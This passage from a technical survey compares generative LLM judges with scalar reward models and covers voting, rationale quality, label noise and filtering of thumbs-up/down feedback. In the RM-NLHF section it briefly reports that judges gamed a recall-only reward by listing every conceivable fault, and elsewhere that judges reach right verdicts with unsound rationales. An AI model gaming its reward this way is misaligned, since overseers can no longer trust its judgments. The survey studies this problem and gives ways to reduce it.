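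It is also unclear whether longer rationales are better. Chen and colleagues varied the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and testing, and accuracy improved as the limit rose. Huang and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from longer reasoning.

### Judges that grade one answer

RM-R1 and Think-J compare two answers, so they aren't designed to grade the single answer behind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. DeepSeek-GRM can score any number of answers, including one. With several answers, it is rewarded when the best one gets the highest score, and with only one, when the score equals the label. J1 also has a version that scores each answer separately. *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward for such judges as 1 if the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Training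 a judge this way requires preference pairs, but using it doesn't, and the order of the answers can't influence it because it sees them one at a time.

Feng and colleagues also report the least encouraging results for GRPO. They trained judges with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of preference data, and GRPO did worse than an ordinary scalar model. A 7B judge that compared answers scored 65% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52% on instruction following and 54% on mathematics. The published 7B version of RM-R1 had starter rationales and did about as badly on the same tests, so the lack of them isn't the whole explanation.

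They argue that a reward of 1 or 0 discards what makes the Bradley–Terry loss effective. Their alternative is DWRL, in which the judge writes a rationale about one answer and is then asked "Is this response good?" The score p is the probability it gives to "Yes", averaged over four rationales. If p₊ is the score of the answer people preferred and p₋ that of the rejected one, the predicted chance of that preference is p₊ / (p₊ + p₋). Training maximises the logarithm of this chance, and differentiating it gives two weights.

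The first weight applies to the whole pair and equals p₋ / (p₊ + p₋), so pairs the judge ranks incorrectly count for more, as with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second weight divides credit among the rationales. Suppose four rationales about the preferred answer lead to "Yes" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their shares of the total are 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. An equal share would be 0.25, so training makes the first rationale more likely, leaves the second unchanged and makes the other two less likely. For the rejected answer, training does the reverse.

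With this objective, the 7B judge scored 70%, 61% and 85% on the three tests. When Feng and colleagues removed the first weight from a 3B judge, its accuracy on the mathematics pairs fell from 82% to 62%.

Critic-RM is a hybrid that writes a rationale, then feeds it and the answer to a scalar layer that produces the score. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample several rationales for each answer, and each rationale comes with a provisional grade from 1 to 10. They keep a preference pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average grade, then merge the rationales or select the best. Rationale writing improves with several passes over the data, but the scalar layer overfits after one, so training focuses on rationales at first and shifts to scores only in the last pass.

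### Voting over several judgments

A reasoning judge can reach different verdicts on the same pair when it samples a new rationale. Engineers can run it several times and take the majority verdict, or add up the scores if it grades answers. In DeepSeek-GRM, adding 32 scores from 1 to 10 gives a total between 32 and 320, which can separate answers that would tie in a single judgment.

Voting reinforces the judge's usual verdict, so it helps only on pairs that the judge gets right more often than not. If the judge is right 70% of the time on a particular pair, a majority of five independent judgments is right 84% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

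The measured gains from voting are accordingly modest. Mahan and colleagues found that a vote over 32 judgments added between 1.6 and 4.9 points, depending on the training data and the test. DeepSeek-GRM's average rose from 67.9% with one sample to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. This overstates the benefit somewhat, because those samples include deliberate randomness. When the judge always picked the most probable next token instead, a single judgment scored 69.9%, so 32 times the computation added about one point.

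Liu and colleagues gained more by filtering the judgments before voting. They trained a scalar model to predict whether each judgment is correct and counted only the half it scored highest, which raised the average to 72.0% with eight samples and 72.8% with 32. Even eight samples may be too many when training a policy. Raychev and colleagues found modest gains from 5 and 16 votes and decided to use one judgment for each order of the answers.

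### Right verdicts for bad reasons

All of these rewards depend on the verdict, so GRPO raises the probability of every rationale that ends in the correct verdict, whether or not the reasoning is sound. This is a bigger problem for a judge choosing between two answers, which can be right half the time by guessing, than it is in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number.

In one of Con-J's judgments, the rationale contradicts the verdict. The problem is to work out how many metres a day soldiers must build over the last two days to finish a 2,000-metre line, after averaging 350 metres a day for the first three. One answer gets 700 because of a subtraction error, and the other correctly gets 475. The judge picks the correct answer, but its rationale calls the wrong one "straightforward and accurate". Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade rationales from five stages of training.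 As the judge became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. The rationale in the sickle-cell example has a similar flaw, because one of the two symptoms RM-R1 objected to was loss of vision, which the disease can cause by damaging the retina.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's criticisms with the human ones. Among correct verdicts, the rationale was flawed in 44% of cases for a 7B version of RM-R1, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Some rationales contained false criticisms. Others listed minor faults and missed the main one. For example, a judge comparing two messages to a friend who had lost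 his job criticised one as too sombre but didn't mention that the other dismissed his feelings.

These percentages are approximate. The researchers checked the measure on only 49 hand-labelled rationales, and it was right on 45. The simpler method of asking Gemini directly whether a rationale is sound was right on 36. The measure may also be too strict, since a judge can have a good reason that the human annotator didn't mention.

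The same comparison can serve as a reward. In the training method of Wang and colleagues, RM-NLHF, a judgment earns

- −1 if its format is invalid
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the rationale doesn't match the human critique
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the rationale matches

where λ is between 0 and 1. To test for a match, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both texts and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the judge found. The threshold is 0.5. If the human made two points and the judge made three, one of them shared, the score is 0.4 and there is no bonus. If the judge found both, the score is 0.8. Counting only the share of human points found would let a judge win by listing every conceivable fault, and Wang and colleagues did see reward hacking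 with that version.

The bonus changes which judgments GRPO reinforces. Suppose a group contains four judgments: one wrong, two right for bad reasons and one right for good reasons. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the three correct judgments each get an advantage of 0.58. With λ at 1, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so GRPO no longer reinforces the two judgments that were right for bad reasons.

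Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the judge's text, and used it for the pairs without critiques. MetaRM must be retrained constantly on new judgments, because its accuracy declines as the judge's writing changes. Giving the bonus where critiques exist and the plain reward elsewhere did worse than using no bonus.

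On seven benchmarks, the bonus raised a 7B judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) That is a small gain for a 26% increase in the time each training step takes. The effect on the rationales looks larger. The judge trained on verdicts alone relied on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the judge trained with the bonus used words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often.

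Wang and colleagues also tested whether the new rationales were more useful. They had each judge criticise the same draft answers, then told Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise the drafts, changing only what the criticism called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct when the criticism came from the RM-NLHF judge, and 82.3% when it came from the judge trained on verdicts alone. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

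## Generative and scalar reward models compared

A team can train either kind of reward model on a set of labelled answers. On questions that resemble the training data, a scalar model usually ranks answers about as well as a generative judge, and sometimes better. On unfamiliar questions, the judge is usually more accurate, by a margin that varies a lot between experiments. A judge that writes rationales is hundreds of times slower than a scalar model.

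The most informative experiments train generative and scalar reward models from the same base model on the same labels, but only a handful exist. Leaderboards are less informative because the models on them differ in size, base model and training data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Mahan and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B. After training on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, a Bradley–Terry scalar model matched the answer-only judge and STaR-DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, which was new to all three, STaR-DPO did best and the scalar model scored below both judges. The gap was widest on safety questions, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the next best model, which reads both answers together and outputs one number, scored 81.8%.

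The contrast was sharper for models trained on UltraInteract, a collection of preference pairs about mathematics, code and logic. The scalar model scored about 94% on held-out pairs and STaR-DPO scored 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scalar model fell below 50%, worse than guessing, while STaR-DPO scored 87.2%. The same Llama model with only a prompt scored 76.6%, so the scalar model had learned something from UltraInteract that misled it on these questions.

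STaR-DPO's scores come from majority votes over 32 judgments per pair, each with its own rationale. With a single judgment, the version trained on UltraFeedback scored 78–79% on RewardBench, no better than the answer-only judge, so its lead over that judge came from voting.

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for the scalar model on familiar data. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 43,000 prompts, each with two to eight ranked answers, and measured Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The scalar model scored 0.673 and the judge 0.588, which means they ordered about 84% and 79% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. The scalar model led in all five areas tested, from general chat to safety.

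Con-J is an exception. Ye and colleagues trained a scalar model using the same base model and human preferences as Con-J. It scored 69.4% in creative writing, three points below Con-J. In mathematics and code, the two models scored almost the same.

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison on unfamiliar data at two model sizes. The table gives its results and those of Lee and colleagues. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors and is unaffected by style, while JudgeBench and PPE Correctness test whether it can identify correct answers to hard questions.

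| Experiment | Test | Scalar | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Mu and colleagues, 3B | RM-Bench | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| | JudgeBench | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| Wang, Mu and colleagues, 8B | RM-Bench | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| | JudgeBench | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| Lee and colleagues, 4B | RM-Bench | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| | PPE Correctness | 65.8% | 64.0% |

The judge wins five of the six comparisons, mostly by two or three points. Its largest win, on RM-Bench in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, comes mainly from mathematics, where it scored 90.9% and the scalar model scored 71.1%. On code they were only 1.4 points apart, and on safety the scalar model was slightly ahead. On PPE Correctness, the judge did better at mathematics but about ten points worse at both programming and following instructions. The untrained judge had scored 67.2% there, so training made it worse. Each of these models was trained only once,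 so the smaller differences are hard to trust.

The 8B version of GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, but it was trained on more data than the scalar model. A separate model, trained on 40,500 pairs with human explanations, wrote rationales for a million labelled pairs. GRAM-R² then labelled 1.5 million new pairs over three rounds and trained on those that passed a majority vote and a confidence check. Its ten-point lead over the scalar model on RM-Bench therefore reflects the extra data as well as the type of model.

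There are two plausible explanations for the judge's advantage on new material. *GRAM* (2025), which found the same split between familiar and unfamiliar tests, suggests that shortcuts are harder for judges to memorise because each training example contains instructions and two answers in a single text. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that a scalar model needs a new output layer with random initial values, while a judge keeps using the writing ability it acquired in pretraining.

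A reward model that is better at ranking isn't necessarily better for training. *RRC* (2026) reports a judge that was clearly better at ranking than a scalar model trained on the same labels, but only marginally better as a source of scores for reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues also found that the most accurate judge need not produce the best policy.

### Noisy labels

The effect of label noise on scalar models is fairly well measured. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, reversed a share of the labels at random before training a 3B scalar model. Its average accuracy over several datasets was 72.4% with no labels reversed, 67.8% with 20% reversed and 63.4% with 40%. The size of the drop depended heavily on the training dataset. With 20% reversed, the model trained on one dataset lost 14 points on RewardBench, while the models trained on the other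 two lost less than two points.

Zhang and colleagues trained two scalar models side by side without using a judge. In each batch, each model selected the pairs whose labels best matched its own scores, and the other model trained on those pairs. With 20% of labels reversed, this method reached 74.2%, higher than ordinary training on the original labels. With 40% reversed, it reached 68.2%. Like the loss corrections for clicks, the method needs an estimate of the noise rate, which it uses to decide how many pairs to drop.

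Wrong labels can also do damage that accuracy doesn't fully measure. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped up to half the labels in a public preference dataset and trained two small scalar models. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other, while accuracy changed much less. The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that point the labels are pure noise, but the model still tended to score longer answers higher.

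Few experiments train a judge and a scalar model on the same noisy labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) is one that does, using a judge that grades answers against rubrics. With 10–20% of labels reversed, the judge's best score on RewardBench was higher than with clean labels. *PaTaRM* attributes this to mild noise disrupting superficial shortcuts, but chance variation between runs could also explain it. With 50% reversed, the scalar model scored no better than guessing, while the judge's score fell much less.

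The 50% result shows that a judge has a useful ability to fall back on, but not that it learns more from noisy labels than a scalar model does. When half the labels are reversed, they carry no information, so a scalar model has nothing to learn. A judge can compare answers before any training, and meaningless labels need not erase that ability. Scalar models hold up reasonably well when some information remains. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a scalar model scored 84.3% on RewardBench with clean labels and 75.7% when random labels replaced half of them. It dropped to 53.2% only when all the labels were random.

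Random reversals also imitate users' mistakes poorly, because those mistakes tend to favour particular kinds of answer. Ye and colleagues came closer by deliberately biasing mathematics pairs in which a correct answer was preferred to a wrong one. In a chosen share of the training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in everyday language and the wrong one in formal language. In a second version, it lengthened the correct answer by adding a restatement at the end. A model could then do well in training by learning the style and ignoring the mathematics. The test pairs had the opposite bias, to reveal whether a model had done this.

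Con-J was more robust than the scalar model to both the style and length biases. Ye and colleagues also trained a version of Con-J that wrote no rationales. It did significantly worse than the full version when the style bias affected more than 20% of the pairs, or the length bias more than 33%. On ordinary test pairs, the rationales made no difference. The experiment suits judges because a judge can work through a mathematics problem to find out which answer is right. A judge has less to check when the bias concerns tone or friendliness, as is often the case with thumbs-up ratings.

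### Few labels

LLM judges seem to need fewer labels than other kinds of reward model. *GFRIEND* (2025) trained a judge on about 3,000 preference pairs. In every test, the judge outperformed other kinds of reward model trained on the same number of pairs, and in some cases it matched models trained on the full set of 80,000.

A rougher comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning judge from Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs. It averaged 84.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same base, averaged 83.2% after training on 20 million labels. The test isn't matched because the labels differed, but the thousandfold difference in quantity is large enough to allow for a lot of error. The judge's higher average comes entirely from RM-Bench, and the scalar model scored higher on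 RewardBench and JudgeBench.

This works only if the base model can reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a judge from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct failed, but training one from a smaller model that already reasoned before answering succeeded. Starting from a general-purpose judge also helps when there are very few labels. With only 1,000 pairs about science and mathematics, Wang, Mu and colleagues got 17.1 points higher accuracy by adapting GRAM-R² than by training a judge from an ordinary language model.

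### A scalar model trained on user reactions

WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on WildChat conversations, is the best evidence for a scalar model. It learned from 186,000 single answers, without preference pairs. A language model sorted the users' reactions, after some cleaning, into four levels: explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4).

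These levels have an order, but nothing guarantees that the steps between them are equal. Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, which turns each label into three yes-or-no questions. Is the level y above 1? Above 2? Above 3? The loss adds up the usual yes-or-no loss for each:

loss = −Σₖ [ I(y > k) × log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) × log(1 − P(y > k)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

where I(y > k) is 1 if the level is above k and 0 otherwise, and P is the model's probability given the conversation and the answer. The score is the expected level:

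R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.7. The loss is 0.84 if the user's reaction was at level 3, 1.24 at level 2 and 3.44 at level 1, so a reaction far from the prediction changes the model much more than one nearby. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have only two levels, which leaves one question, and the loss becomes the ordinary yes-or-no loss.

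The 8B version does best where style is misleading:

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |

In RM-Bench Hard, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The two larger models, trained on preference pairs, do about as well as guessing on this test. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward does better because real users complain about long answers that are wrong.

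The base model probably explains part of the difference, since WildReward starts from the newer Qwen3. Lee and colleagues also started from a Qwen3 model when they trained a 4B scalar model on ordinary preference data, and it scored 61.6% on RM-Bench Hard. WildReward's 4B version scored 68.6%, so learning from user reactions may also have helped. Lee and colleagues' 4B judge scored 75.9%.

### Calibration

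A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To test WildReward's calibration, Peng and colleagues converted the gap between two answers' scores into a confidence, using half of RM-Bench Normal to fit the conversion and the other half to check it. Confidence and accuracy differed by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 points for ArmoRM, a scalar model trained on preference pairs. About half the pairs had a score gap above 0.2, and WildReward's accuracy on those was 87%. A team could accept its rankings of these pairs and send the rest to an LLM judge or a person.

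WildReward's scores can also be compared across prompts, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss only constrains the difference between scores for answers to the same prompt. On 948 held-out WildChat answers, WildReward was better than pair-trained models at scoring answers users liked above answers they disliked, even when the answers were to different prompts. The test favored WildReward because the same procedure had produced its training labels and the test labels.

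It is harder to get a calibrated score from a reasoning judge. One option is to use the probability of its verdict token, but *RRC* reports that once the judge has written its reasons, it often puts nearly all the probability on one verdict. A judge that has written that A is clearly better will give "A" a probability close to 1, even if its next rationale would favour B. Converting this probability to a score gap with log(p / (1 − p)) magnifies small differences near 1, so 0.99 gives a gap of 4.6 and 0.999 gives 6.9. Votes over several rationales are more informative. If 24 out of 32 favour A, the gap is 1.1. But a unanimous vote gives an infinite gap, so the team has to cap it.

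### Reasons first, then a number

In hybrid models, the judge writes a rationale and a scalar layer produces the score. Critic-RM works this way, but its training selects rationales by the grades written in them, and these may not be the rationales that help the scalar layer most. Lee and colleagues' LatentRM trains the judge and the scalar layer towards the same goal.

1. A language model reads the prompt and all the candidate answers. It writes rubrics, assesses each answer, and gives each a written score from 0 to 10.
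2. A scalar model, which starts as a copy of the first, reads all of this and outputs its own score for each answer.
3. The Bradley–Terry rule, extended to more than two answers, turns those scores into a probability for the ranking in the labels.
4. Training adjusts the scalar model to raise this probability. It rewards each rationale with the probability's logarithm, minus the average for the eight rationales on the same prompt.

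Suppose there are only two rationales, which lead the scalar model to assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the correct ranking. The logarithms are −0.11 and −0.51, which average −0.31. Subtracting the average gives the first rationale an advantage of +0.20 and the second −0.20. A reward for correct verdicts would score both rationales equally.

LatentRM reached a τ of 0.712 on familiar data, above the scalar model's 0.673. It also scored 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness, ahead of both the judge and the scalar model. Most of this gain comes from combining a rationale with a scalar score, however it is trained. A simpler hybrid, which rewarded the rationale when its written scores ranked the answers correctly, came within about a point of LatentRM on all three measures. Each was run only once, so it is hard to tell whether the shared training goal matters.

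### The cost of a rationale

A reasoning judge uses more compute the more tokens it generates, and hybrids like LatentRM use compute both to generate the rationale and to run a second model on it.

Wu and colleagues timed their Qwen3-8B judge in two modes. In the fast mode, its first token is the verdict, which takes about as much computation as a scalar model. In the slow mode, it reasons first. Each judgment took 0.117 seconds in the fast mode and 27 seconds in the slow mode. Judging 10,000 ratings one after another would therefore take 20 minutes or 75 hours. A team that cleans its ratings once can wait 75 hours, or run many judgments in parallel to finish sooner. The delay is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, which needs many groups of answers judged at every training step. Judging a single group of 64 answers one after another would take 7.5 seconds in the fast mode and 29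 minutes in the slow mode.

The extra reasoning time raised average accuracy over the three benchmarks from 77.6% to 84.2%. Out of 14,632 test pairs, reasoning corrected a wrong fast verdict on 1,803 and changed a correct one to a wrong one on 860.

One compromise is to reason only about difficult pairs. Wu and colleagues' judge first gives a fast verdict, then checks two signs of doubt: a small difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B", and a high total probability on tokens that aren't verdicts. If both suggest more doubt than is typical of the judge's correct verdicts in training, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which switches the judge to its slow reasoning mode. The judge can reuse its earlier computation on the prompt and answers, so switching adds little compute.

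This kept average accuracy at 84.3% and reduced the tokens written by 22.5%. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where most pairs are hard. The judge stopped after its fast verdict on 5,687 pairs and was wrong on 214 of them, but reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those. *CAMEL* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the judge reflects further only when its first verdict has low confidence.

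### Checking the model's work

Engineers can audit a scalar model only by comparing its scores with things they can measure. *Aligning to Illusions* found the growing dependence on length this way. The method works well for problems engineers already suspect but poorly for ones nobody has thought of.

A rationale gives engineers more information than a scalar score does, even though it may not be the real reason for the verdict. To test whether Con-J's rationales contain useful information, Ye and colleagues gave them to the untrained model. Its verdicts became more accurate, and rationales from later stages of Con-J's training helped more. The best rationales helped about as much as GPT-4o's.

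Hybrid models weaken the link between the written rationale and the final ranking. Lee and colleagues found that LatentRM's scalar layer often ranks answers correctly when the written scores rank them wrongly. This helps accuracy, but in these cases an engineer who reads only the rationale would be wrong about which answer won.

A rationale can also help expose a bad label. Ye and colleagues list one example as a mistake by Con-J. The question asks for the date 30 days before August 12, 2021. One answer works it out as July 13, and the other just gives July 12. Con-J picked July 13, citing "correct date subtraction logic". The label favours July 12, and GPT-4o gave the rationale 2 out of 5 for correctness. But July 13 is the right date, and checking the rationale's claim against a calendar would have shown that the label was wrong.

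## Deciding whether a thumb was deserved

Before training on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a team can have a judge predict the click from the conversation. If the prediction is wrong, the click may have been undeserved, or the judge may have made a mistake. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, the judge predicted 61% of ratings correctly on a test where predicting a like every time would have scored 52.5%. With a judge that weak, a team has to be careful how it handles clicks that don't match the judge's predictions.

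### Six headings, then a prediction

Quark's judge reads the conversation so far, the user's question and the answer. It then looks for faults under six headings:

| Heading | Typical faults |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Wrong facts, wrong terms, arithmetic errors, ambiguity |
| Logic | Wordiness, overlapping points, buried key points, contradictions |
| Presentation | Typos, cut-off text, poor paragraphing, unhelpful tables |
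| Relevance | Off-topic sentences, no connection to the earlier conversation |
| Completeness | Essential points missing or too thin |
| Utility | No clear view, no guidance on medicines or hospital departments, advice that ignores the user's circumstances |

The judge writes down its findings, including strengths such as thorough coverage, and then predicts a like or a dislike. Suppose a user asks which hospital department treats numb fingers and gets an accurate page about nerves that doesn't name a department. The judge should find a utility fault and predict a dislike, so a thumbs-down would be treated as deserved. If the answer had named the right department and had no other faults, the judge should predict a like, and a thumbs-down would look undeserved.

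The Quark team compared three versions of the judge. One gives no reasons, one gives its label and then explains it, and one gives its reasons before the label.

| | Accuracy | Likes recovered | Dislikes recovered | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 48.5% | 6.7% | 94.7% | 0.378 |
| Label first | 58.0% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 0.578 |
| Reasons first | 61.0% | 87.6% | 31.6% | 0.549 |

"Likes recovered" is the share of liked answers for which the judge predicted a like, and likewise for dislikes. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for likes and dislikes, so a judge can't do well by favouring one of them.

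The team attributes the rise in accuracy from 48.5% to 61.0% to reasoning before the verdict. But the label-first judge, whose explanation comes too late to affect its label, already achieves 9.5 of those 12.5 points. The percentages in the table all fit a test set of 200 answers, 105 liked and 95 disliked. If that was the size, the remaining three points amount to six answers.

The two judges that explain themselves are about equally good at telling liked answers from disliked ones, but the reasons-first judge predicts far more likes. It predicted a like for 88% of the liked answers and 68% of the disliked ones, a gap of 19 points. The label-first judge did so for 61% and 45%, a gap of 16 points. One plausible explanation is that users often dislike an answer for reasons that don't show in the text, and a judge that finds no fault there has nothing to justify predicting a dislike.

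That generosity is why the reasons-first judge has the higher accuracy but the lower macro-F1. (Its published precision figures don't fit its other results. Recalculating them raises its macro-F1 to 0.569, which is still below 0.578.)

### What the filter keeps

The obvious rule is to keep a click only when the judge's prediction agrees with it. Out of every 100 clicks, split 57 to 43 between likes and dislikes, the reasons-first judge would keep

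57 × 0.876 = 49.9 likes and 43 × 0.316 = 13.6 dislikes,

a split of about 79:21. The label-first judge would give 60:40. By the team's own audit of likes and dislikes, a perfect filter would give 63:37.

The Quark team doesn't report whether the test labels were raw clicks or clicks that had been checked. If they were raw, users' mistakes count against the judge, and even a perfect judge would score about 86%. If they were checked, one can estimate what each filter would do to the earlier example of 10,000 clicks. The estimate assumes that the judge makes the same errors whether or not the user's click was reasonable.

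| | No filter | Label first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable likes kept | 5,472 | 3,338 | 4,793 |
| Reasonable dislikes kept | 3,268 | 1,788 | 1,033 |
| Misleading clicks kept | 1,260 | 506 | 284 |
| Misleading share | 12.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |

A low share of misleading clicks doesn't show that a filter works, because a team could discard every dislike without using a judge and only 4.0% of the remaining clicks would be misleading. The reasons-first filter has the lower share on the last line partly because it discards two thirds of the reasonable dislikes, which are the team's best evidence of what its chatbot does badly. Sampling fewer likes would restore the 57:43 balance but wouldn't recover those dislikes, and the remaining ones would overrepresent the faults this judge already detects.

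### Checks for particular mistakes

Judging is easier when the judge only has to detect one kind of mistake. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find users who had complained about a correct refusal. The model reads the request and the answer but not the complaint. It first decides whether the chatbot refused, and if so, whether the request was harmful. The complaint is treated as unjustified if the request was harmful, since the refusal was then correct, and as justified if the request was harmless.

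They ran this check only where the user had rejected or corrected the answer. The check produced 572 corrections, which made their smaller reward model far better at recognising correct refusals but worse on harmless requests. The model's average accuracy across the two kinds of request was 81.2% with the check and 62.8% without it.

The 572 labels explain only part of the gain on refusals. Peng and colleagues also added about 12,000 positive labels for answers whose follow-up message was unclear but closely resembled a nearby message of approval. With the refusal check but without these positive labels, accuracy on refusals was only 68.3%, compared with 90.4% with both. A reward model this sensitive to a few hundred labels would presumably be just as sensitive to errors in the refusal check.

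Another filter separates personal wishes from faults that matter to everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The feedback helps that user, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to people who didn't want them. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each piece of critical feedback would improve the answer for anyone else asking the same question. The filter keeps feedback about factual errors, flawed logic, safety problems and missing crucial information, and rejects requests such as "make it shorter" and needs that come from one user's situation.

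This filter kept 47.9% of the feedback. An annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, but lacked the expertise to assess the rest. Peng and colleagues similarly filtered one of their test sets by hand. Two of them read the complaints and removed any that reflected personal preference.

This line is hard to draw one complaint at a time. One request for a shorter answer is a matter of taste, but if thousands of users make it, the answers are probably too long. Quark's headings always count wordiness as a fault. A team that uses the personal-wishes filter should therefore count the complaints it filters out, by type, before discarding them. The filter also needs the user's words, so it can't assess a thumbs-down that has no comment or follow-up message.

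### Relabelling, dropping and abstaining

When a judge disagrees with a user's rating, the team can reverse the rating or drop it. A judge can also abstain when the evidence is unclear. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes the first two options for preference pairs. GPT-4o scores both answers, and if the rejected answer scores higher, one version of the method removes the pair and the other swaps its labels.

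*RLTHF* (2025) reports an experiment on two public datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, in which the researchers swapped the pairs that a model disputed (25% and 20% of the data, respectively). They then trained policies with DPO. With swapping, the win rate against the starting policy rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on conversations and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries. This is evidence that swapping works better than leaving the labels alone, but the experiment did not test dropping the same pairs.

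Relabelling removes more errors than it creates only if the judge is right in more than half of its disputes. Quark's reasons-first judge would not meet this condition. If its test labels were checked, it would dispute 904 of the 1,032 misleading dislikes in the example, but also 2,235 of the 3,268 reasonable ones, so it would be right 29% of the time. If the labels were raw clicks, it would dispute 2,941 dislikes, of which at most 1,032, or 35%, could be misleading. In both cases, turning the disputed dislikes into likes would create more errors than it removed. The same calculation gives no better result for likes.

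Abstaining is safer, but it has the same weakness as dropping. *AutoRefine* (2026) tests abstaining on code changes by reversing a quarter of the labels at random and having Claude Opus 4.8 review them. The model almost never relabelled anything and set doubtful cases aside instead.

In the first test, defects were often visible in the code. The judge set aside 13 of the 24 good changes wrongly labeled as failures and only 16 of the 73 real failures, which reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. In the second test, the failures weren't visible in the code. The share of wrong labels fell further, from 25.2% to 14.0%, even though the judge could barely tell false failures from real ones. It set aside 19 of the 21 false failures and 20 of the 27 real ones, and dropping every failure label would have worked just as well. In both tests, the judge kept most of the bad changes labeled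 as passing.

A longer experiment suggests how much a few wrong labels can matter. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model shop in a simulated online store. After each attempt, a simulated user reacted and a separate judge interpreted the reaction. Each night, the model trained on the attempts the judge had accepted. This judge works the opposite way from Quark's. It reads the user's request, next action and words, but not what the shopping model did. It can rate the attempt as exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear. The model learns nothing from attempts rated unclear.

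Kongsilp built three versions of the judge. The first was trained mainly on the WildChat labels of Peng and colleagues, and it treated warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise. The second was trained on a larger model's labels and made the same mistake. In one case, the shopping model had bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence.

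Three of the five runs with this second version trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Their test scores fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 and never recovered, while runs trained on true outcomes reached 62.

In the third version, the judge decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if so, how good the result was. The model learns from the reaction only if the judge is confident about both. On 2,622 recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite give-ups and complaints that the judge read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also reduced the share of real approvals that the judge accepted from 70% to 59%.

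Four of the five runs with the third version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after training on a single give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes. They had about two attempts a day to learn from, while the runs that used true outcomes had about 20. Having so few may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this, and some earlier runs with even fewer kept their gains for two weeks.

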